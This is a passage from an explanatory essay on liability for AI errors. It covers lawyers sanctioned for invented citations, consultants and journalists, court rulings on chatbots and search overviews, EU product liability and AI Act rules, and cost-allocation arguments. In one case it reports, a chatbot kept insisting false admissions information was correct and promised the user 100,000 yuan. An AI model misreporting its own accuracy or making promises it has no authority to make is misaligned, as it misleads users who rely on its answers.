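| Delaware, federal court | Three lawyers | The court | Two of them |
| Delaware, Court of Chancery | The signing lawyer, a junior lawyer, a paralegal | The opposing lawyers | The signing lawyer |
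| England | The prosecutor, the Chief Crown Prosecutor | The child's lawyers | Nobody |

In all five cases, a judge or an opponent found the error after the side that made it had missed it. Opponents want to find mistakes, whereas a colleague who reads a draft at the last minute mostly wants it finished. But these cases can't show that colleagues are poor checkers in general, because no court writes about an invented case that a colleague catches before the brief goes out.

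Opposing lawyers don't reliably catch these errors either. Payne's lawyer missed the false citations, although his client's freedom was at stake. In an earlier CPS case, about extradition to Romania, two invented authorities passed from one CPS document into another, written by a junior barrister. They also got through the stage at which the court decides whether to hear an appeal, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026).

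### Tools that seem to have checked already

Some of these lawyers had used a product built for legal work rather than a general chatbot, and may have assumed that it verified its own citations. The city's drafter in Mississippi said her firm's research software came from a company the firm had met at a legal training course. In *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), a lawyer filed several invented citations from a legal research tool called Descrybe.AI, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut. Other cases involved Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two best-known legal databases. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named a tool, six involved Westlaw's AI products and three involved LexisNexis's.

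AI legal research products usually search a collection of real cases, then use a language model to write an answer from the results. This makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misdescribe a real one. Magesh and colleagues tested leading products and found false or unsupported claims in 17% to 33% of answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). At the 17% rate, a lawyer who relies on ten answers has an 84% chance that at least one contains such a claim (1 − 0.83¹⁰), if the errors are independent. The tests used versions from 2024, and current products may do much better.

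A lawyer who trusts a tool advertised as free of hallucinations has a better excuse than one who pasted an answer from a free chatbot. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers hadn't understood that AI tools can be wrong, and argues that companies shouldn't let their marketing undermine their disclaimers. But the advertising explains only why a lawyer believed the citation, not why the lawyer never opened the case, which normally takes a few seconds in the same product.

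Judges are also less willing to excuse ignorance of AI hallucinations than they were in 2023. The plaintiff's drafter in Mississippi told Judge Aycock that she didn't know what a hallucinated case was, but the judge didn't believe her. A federal appeals court had already ruled in 2026 that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, it no longer was.

### What the bar asks of lawyers and their supervisors

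The American Bar Association, the largest organisation of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is influential because it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form, but it doesn't bind anyone by itself.

To be competent under the opinion, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, but they don't have to become experts. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program on a sample of contracts, for example, may not have to reread every contract it summarises. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking if the lawyer's experience with it gives good reason to rely on it.

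Here, as in the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile, a lower error rate justifies less checking. But courts have been stricter about citations. No court in the rulings above accepted a tool's good record as a substitute for looking up the case. The difference makes sense, because a lawyer can look up a case in a minute but might need weeks to reread ten thousand contracts.

The opinion requires managers to set clear policies on the use of AI, and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them. A partner who lets a trainee use a chatbot without instructions may therefore break the rules even if the partner never uses one.

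Newer rules mostly restate the duty to verify in plainer words. The Supreme Court of Georgia's rules make lawyers responsible for seeing that filings are "carefully checked for truthfulness and accuracy". UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court could make lawyers declare that they understand AI can be wrong, but expects some to sign the declaration and still file invented cases, just as they already sign the briefs containing them.

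### Consultants, journalists, scientists and programmers

Management consultants don't need a licence, so a client who receives a bad report has no licensing body to complain to. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report on the welfare compliance system to the country's employment department for about A$440,000. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed that it cited nonexistent works. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

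Deloitte repaid the money as a firm, while in most of the court cases the court penalized the individual lawyer. Deloitte's client had a contract with the firm and could enforce it without knowing which employee had used the model. The manufacturer in the dishwasher case would be in the same position as Deloitte's client, though a partial refund would cover little of its €6 million loss.

In most countries no body licenses newspapers, and the blame for an AI error can fall on the person in the weakest position. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. A freelance writer had compiled it with AI for a syndicate that sells material to newspapers, and hadn't checked it. The syndicate dropped the writer. The *Sun-Times* newsroom had not approved the list. The paper apologised and didn't charge subscribers for the supplement.

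Scientific journals have settled in advance who is responsible for AI errors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, rules out chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including the parts a model wrote. Like Rule 11, this policy assigns responsibility without determining who contributed what.

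A court may object to how AI was used even when nobody identifies a false fact. An English police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a "tear-jerking" personal statement that would secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but let the four-year sentence stand. The *Guardian* reported that the officer had lost frontline duties, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

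Software projects also use signatures. A programmer who submits code to Linux, the operating system behind most of the world's servers, adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute it. The project doesn't let AI tools add that line. A person has to review what the tool wrote, sign it and take responsibility for it. Most companies are less strict. A colleague approves each change and answers only to the employer if it fails.

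Programmers are also the first to face more AI output than they can carefully review. Suppose an AI agent writes 6,000 lines of code a day and a reviewer can read 300 lines an hour with care. Each day's code then needs 20 hours of review. The reviewer can still sign for all of it, but the signature will be much weaker evidence that someone checked the code carefully.

### Should the signatory answer for everything?

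The signature rule has two large advantages. Everyone knows beforehand who will have to answer for the work, so the responsibility gap that worried Matthias can hardly arise. That person also usually has a chance to check the work before it does any harm.

How much lawyers check their citations depends on the penalty for errors. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing an invented case, and a judge or opponent notices half of such cases. The chance of getting caught is 2.5%. At $250 an hour, confirming that all 20 cases exist takes about ten minutes and costs about $42, so it pays if the penalty is above about $1,700. Reading them properly takes four hours and costs $1,000, so it pays only if the penalty is above $40,000.

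On these invented figures, a $2,500 fine is large enough to make a lawyer confirm that the cases exist but far too small to make the lawyer read them. Suspensions, referrals to the bar and published orders make the penalty much heavier, and a lawyer may value their reputation at far more than $40,000. Lawyers also have better reasons to read cases than fear of punishment, such as wanting to win.

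The evidence that sanctions deter is weak. Cases kept increasing for more than two years after *Mata*, but AI use was growing too, and there might have been more cases without the sanctions. The plaintiff's drafter in Mississippi apologised to Judge Aycock in January 2026. In March she filed two more documents that cited invented authorities, this time in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April.

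Honesty after the error may be easier to influence. An appeals court said in 2026 that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty on one lawyer if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In another matter, according to Brinsa, the US Justice Department's misconduct office found that a government lawyer had knowingly broken professional rules. The lawyer had blamed false quotations on a draft filed by mistake, without revealing that AI had produced them. Courts learn what went wrong much sooner if lawyers expect to benefit from telling them.

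The main objection to the signature rule is that the signer may have had no time to check, like the analyst with 60 countries to cover. The local lawyers in Judge Aycock's case could have read the filings, and the Delaware lawyer who chaired an AI subcommittee could hardly claim ignorance. But if a prosecutor's office buys an AI tool and cuts its research staff, the court sees only a lawyer who signed without reading. The managers who made reading impractical may never appear before it.

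After the Romanian extradition case, the CPS told the judge that "the operative cause was human error in the failure to verify the authorities", as Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports. That may well be accurate, but an organisation that had given its lawyers too little time would say the same thing, and a court couldn't tell the difference from the statement alone. If courts only ever consider who signed the filing, holding the signer responsible can create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

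Some courts scrutinize the organizations that lawyers work for. Georgia's Supreme Court admonished the prosecutor's office, and Delaware's Court of Chancery made the firm justify itself. Making firms jointly responsible unless they can show real safeguards gives them a reason to train and supervise their staff, but the effect depends on what courts count as a safeguard. In the Delaware case, Vice Chancellor Will asked the firm about its policies, how it had communicated them, its training, and its procedures and technology for checking citations, but she didn't ask directly how much time its lawyers had to check. She had no particular reason to ask in that case, but if courts never ask, a firm can protect itself with a policy document and a training course while keeping deadlines that make the policy impossible to follow.

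A strict rule is fair for citations because anyone who signs a brief nearly always has time to look up the cases. When the workload is 6,000 lines of code a day, whoever set it should share responsibility for errors, as with the 60-country forecast.

This kind of discipline doesn't apply to the makers of the tools. Rule 11 covers the lawyers, firms and parties who bring a document before a court, and the Mississippi order doesn't name the research tool that the city's drafter used. The discipline also doesn't compensate anyone. The four lawyers' fines went to the court's registry, while their clients lost their trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers.

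## Who pays when a joint error causes loss

To recover its €6 million, the manufacturer has to claim damages, because fining the analyst or banning his manager would not return the money. The rules differ between countries, but the manufacturer would normally claim first against the firm that sold the report.

### The client against the consulting firm

The firm's contract with the client normally requires the firm to work with reasonable care. The client may also be able to sue for negligence, but must then show that the firm owed it a duty of care, fell below the expected standard, and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. Courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, meaning money lost without injury or property damage. They are more willing to do so when a professional adviser knew that the client would rely on the advice, as the consultants did.

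The main dispute would be about the standard of care. A professional has to do what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done, but doesn't have to be right every time. The firm might well win if the analyst had phoned a supplier and misunderstood the answer, but it would probably lose if nobody had phoned anyone.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, under which skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. This is nearly the same as the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, except that it counts the whole loss. Under Hand's formula, skipping the €20 phone call is plainly careless.

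AI can change what counts as reasonable care. As more people learn that language models invent things, copying an answer unchecked becomes harder to defend. But a professional might also be careless not to use AI. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand's court still held these owners liable, because a whole trade can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

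A patient could one day make the same argument about a doctor who didn't consult a model. GPT-5's results in the kidney trial would support the patient's case, though a court would want evidence from real clinics. The mock jurors who judged radiologists more harshly when an AI had found the bleed were already reasoning this way. A careful professional can meet both duties by consulting the model and then checking its answer, but someone who has time for only one could be faulted for skipping the other.

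The client doesn't have to work out whether the analyst or the manager was more at fault, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. The analyst also couldn't pay €6 million. The firm itself can be careless too, as with the 60-country deadline, so a damages claim can cover a decision that a disciplinary hearing might miss.

The firm has two defences that could greatly reduce what it pays. First, it can argue that its client, a dishwasher manufacturer, should have noticed the mistake. Many legal systems reduce damages when the claimant was careless too, so if a court put a quarter of the fault on the client, the award would fall from €6 million to €4.5 million. Second, the firm's contract may cap its liability. With a €150,000 fee and a cap of twice the fee, the client would recover at most €300,000, or 5% of its loss, unless the law where it sued overrode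 the cap.

### "The chatbot said it"

The firm might also argue that the model made the mistake. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

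The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

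The ruling has had more attention than its legal weight justifies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal discussion list, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) sees it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling also leaves open whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them. The airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model.

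The tribunal's main point should still apply to the consultants. They chose the tool and sold the result as their own advice, so they have even less excuse than the airline for treating the model as a separate party. But the tribunal didn't consider whether the company that built the chatbot should pay.

### The firm against the developer

If the firm pays the client, it may try to recover the money from the model's developer, but the first obstacle is the terms it accepted when it signed up. In its 2025 terms for individual users outside Europe, for example, OpenAI told users to evaluate answers for accuracy and not to treat them as a sole source of truth. It also limited its liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater. Business contracts commonly limit liability to a year's fees too. A consulting firm that pays €30 a month for each of 50 employees pays €18,000 a year,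 which is 0.3% of €6 million.

Some developers promise to defend business customers against claims that an answer infringes copyright, but they seldom make a similar promise about accuracy. This may be because a developer has some control over copyright risk through its choice of training data, but can't tell whether a customer will use a wrong answer in a quiz or to size a warehouse.

Such terms aren't always enforceable, because many countries limit how far a company can exclude liability in standard terms, especially for gross negligence or towards consumers. Even if a liability cap is unenforceable, the firm still has to prove that the developer did something wrong. The warnings also weaken the firm's case, because they make it less reasonable to rely on an unchecked answer.

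### Rulings on developers so far

A Chinese court accepted a defence of this kind in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a user named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot's replies still said the information was correct, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

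The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI cannot make a binding promise and that the chatbot's promise did not count as the company's. It also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. The company had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy, and Liang had shown no actual harm. The court would expect more of a chatbot in a field such as healthcare. It did not address a case in which a wrong answer costs someone €6 million.

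In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false answer about him. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes how a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings, and that Walters had not proved negligence or a loss.

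A German court was much less sympathetic to the argument that users know they should check AI answers. An AI-written overview on Google's search page had linked a Munich publisher to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing it with other companies. In May 2026 the regional court, LG München I (2026), treated the overview as Google's own statement and ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims. Google had argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are normally liable for false statements even if a reader could disprove them, and that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google itself could have compared the overview with its sources, but had not done so even after the publisher complained.

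Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it disagreed with the Munich ruling and planned to appeal. Four days after that ruling, a Berlin court reached a different result, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), holding that Google had not itself used a perfume maker's trademarks when an AI overview listed cheaper imitations. That overview had largely kept to what the linked pages contained, while the overview in the Munich case had added false connections of its own.

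The Munich publisher had a stronger position than Liang because it never used the tool. A warning to users doesn't protect a company that the answer defames. The dishwasher manufacturer didn't use the tool either, but its loss came through a firm that had seen the warnings and could have checked. The manufacturer also lost money by acting on bad advice, and the German rules that protect a company's reputation don't cover such losses. None of these rulings made a developer compensate someone for relying on a wrong answer.

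### What the new EU product rules cover

Under product liability law, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this to software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The new rules will apply to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive will still cover earlier products.

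The directive is of little use to most victims of bad advice, because it compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain losses. In each case below, the claimant would also have to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the loss.

| Loss after an AI error | Can the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured by a wrong dose | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, if restoring them costs money or is impossible |
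| An AI agent deletes a consulting firm's files | No, the firm used the data professionally |
| A private investor loses savings on a false claim about a company | No, the loss is purely financial |
| The manufacturer loses €6 million on its warehouse | No, the loss is purely financial and the claimant is a company |

Under the text, purely financial loss should not trigger liability by itself. Claims under contract or ordinary negligence remain possible, but the developer's terms and warnings complicate them.

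Even an injured patient might face a dispute over what counts as a product, because the directive's introduction excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer could argue that a wrong dose is information, and the patient could reply that software that produces wrong doses is defective. The patient seems to have the better case because the system is meant to produce answers, but the courts have not yet decided.

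The patient would then have to show that the system lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A court must consider both the product's instructions, which helps a developer that gave clear warnings, and its reasonably foreseeable use. After several years of experiments on overreliance, a developer can hardly claim that it could not foresee a tired doctor accepting a fluent answer. If the developer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the system was defective.

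### The directive that the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make ordinary fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. One parliamentary committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and the withdrawal notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

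Unlike the product rules, the proposal would have applied to any kind of loss that national law compensates, including financial loss. But it would probably not have helped the manufacturer. Its introduction excluded cases where an AI only gave advice and a person then decided what to do, on the grounds that one can trace the harm to that person as easily as if no AI had been involved. That is true of the analyst's copied figure, but less true of the three-week conversation, where nobody can say who contributed which idea.

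### A legal duty to counter automation bias

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must supply each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, though some of the measures may be for the organisation using the system to carry out.

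Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Article 14 also covers only high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. It doesn't cover a market estimate for a dishwasher manufacturer.

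*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The consulting firm, not the developer, sets the deadline. Awareness is also a modest goal, since many people in the experiments knew that AI makes mistakes and accepted them anyway.

The Act does currently place one duty on the consulting firm, which is to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed this duty from July 2026.

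Breaking these rules wouldn't automatically entitle the client to damages. The Munich court noted that the Act provides only for a complaint to a regulator, in addition to any remedies under other laws. A breach could still help someone prove a case. Under the product directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A patient injured after a doctor overrelied on a high-risk system might therefore be able to use a breach of Article 14 to show a defect.

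### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

Existing law mostly leaves the loss with the firm or its client. Whether that is good depends on what liability is for. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that one of the main purposes of liability is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. On this view, the law should put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whether or not they deserve blame.

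Suppose 2% of a model's market estimates contain a serious error, and each error that reaches a client costs €50,000. The expected loss is €1,000 per estimate. The developer could halve the errors by spending €60 per estimate on better training and testing. The firm could check each estimate in five minutes for €5.

The check finds 90% of errors like the forgotten lifetime, but none like the leased dishwashers error. A local expert would find the leasing errors but charge €1,500, more than the expected loss. The table shows the total cost per estimate, including precautions, if all errors were of one kind.

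| Error | Nobody acts | Firm checks | Developer improves the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten lifetime | €1,000 | €105 | €560 | €115 |
| Unknown leasing | €1,000 | €1,005 | €560 | €565 |

The firm should bear the loss from the forgotten lifetime, because it will then spend €5 on a check to avoid €900 of expected losses, bringing the total cost to €105. If the developer had to pay instead, it would improve the model, but the firm would have no financial reason to check, and the total cost would be €560. For the leasing error, making the firm pay leaves the total cost at €1,000, because the firm has no check worth buying. Making the developer pay cuts it to €560.

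On this argument, a cap of one year's fees makes sense for errors that users can easily catch but not for errors they can't. Developers have two good replies. First, they don't know how much depends on an answer, so if they had to cover every loss, they might refuse to estimate markets at all or charge a student the same premium as a consulting firm. The Hangzhou court similarly worried about discouraging innovation. Second, if the firms using a model bear the losses, they will pay more for accuracy, which gives developers a reason to improve. This works only if buyers can tell which model is more accurate on their own kind of question, and they can't learn much about accuracy on leasing questions from overall test scores.

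It is harder to decide who should pay when the client could have caught the error. A dishwasher manufacturer could have spotted the missing lifetime just by reading the explanation. But if the firm never had to pay for errors that an alert client would notice, it would have less reason to check its work for clients who know nothing about the subject. Reducing the award is therefore probably better than refusing it.

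### Why splitting the loss can backfire

Splitting the loss equally between the firm and the developer can leave everyone worse off when precautions are expensive, even though it sounds fair. The firm may skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent but more than the firm's half of that loss. An equal split does no harm when the precaution is very cheap, because a €5 check that saves €900 is still worthwhile to a firm that bears half the loss.

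Suppose the expected loss is again €1,000, but a check that finds 90% of errors now costs the firm €600, and halving the errors costs the developer €300. The firm and the developer each bear half of any remaining loss, plus the cost of their own precautions.

| | Firm's cost | Developer's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | €500 | €500 | €1,000 |
| Firm checks | €650 | €50 | €700 |
| Developer improves the model | €250 | €550 | €800 |
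| Both | €625 | €325 | €950 |

The firm saves money by not checking, and the developer saves money by leaving the model as it is, whatever the other does. So neither acts, and the total cost is €1,000. If the firm bore the whole loss, it would check, and the total would fall to €700. Making the developer bear the whole loss would still lower the total to €800, even though prevention costs the developer more than it costs the firm.

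Courts can avoid this by making the division depend on what each party did. If the firm pays the whole loss when it skips a worthwhile check and none of it when it does the check, it will spend €600 on checking to avoid paying €1,000, and the developer will bear the remaining €100. Negligence law works roughly like this if courts can tell which precautions were worthwhile. For AI, they often can't yet. The developer's test results would help, but a court may never see them if the contract keeps the developer out of the case.

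### What insurers cover

In practice, an insurer might pay much of the €6 million. Consultants and lawyers usually carry professional indemnity insurance, called errors and omissions cover in the United States. A policy that covers careless advice and doesn't mention AI would normally still apply if a model helped to write the advice.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so the clauses matter more to a company with a public chatbot than to the dishwasher consultants. But the American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader clause for professional liability and other policies, which excludes claims arising from almost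 any use of AI. A consulting firm with that clause could have to pay for the warehouse alone. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers, courts and regulators among those leaving businesses to pay when a chatbot invents an answer.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a firm and its insurer expect a model to be right 95% of the time and its accuracy drops to 85%, the policy may pay. It may not cover a single error, such as the dishwasher estimate, if the model is still right 95% of the time.

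Full insurance would also weaken the firm's incentive to prevent errors, as with the worker who bears only a tenth of the loss. Even if the firm pays the first €100,000 of any claim and the insurer pays the rest, the firm bears under 2% of a €6 million error. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by raising the premium after a claim, or by asking before they sell the policy who checks the figures and how much time they get.
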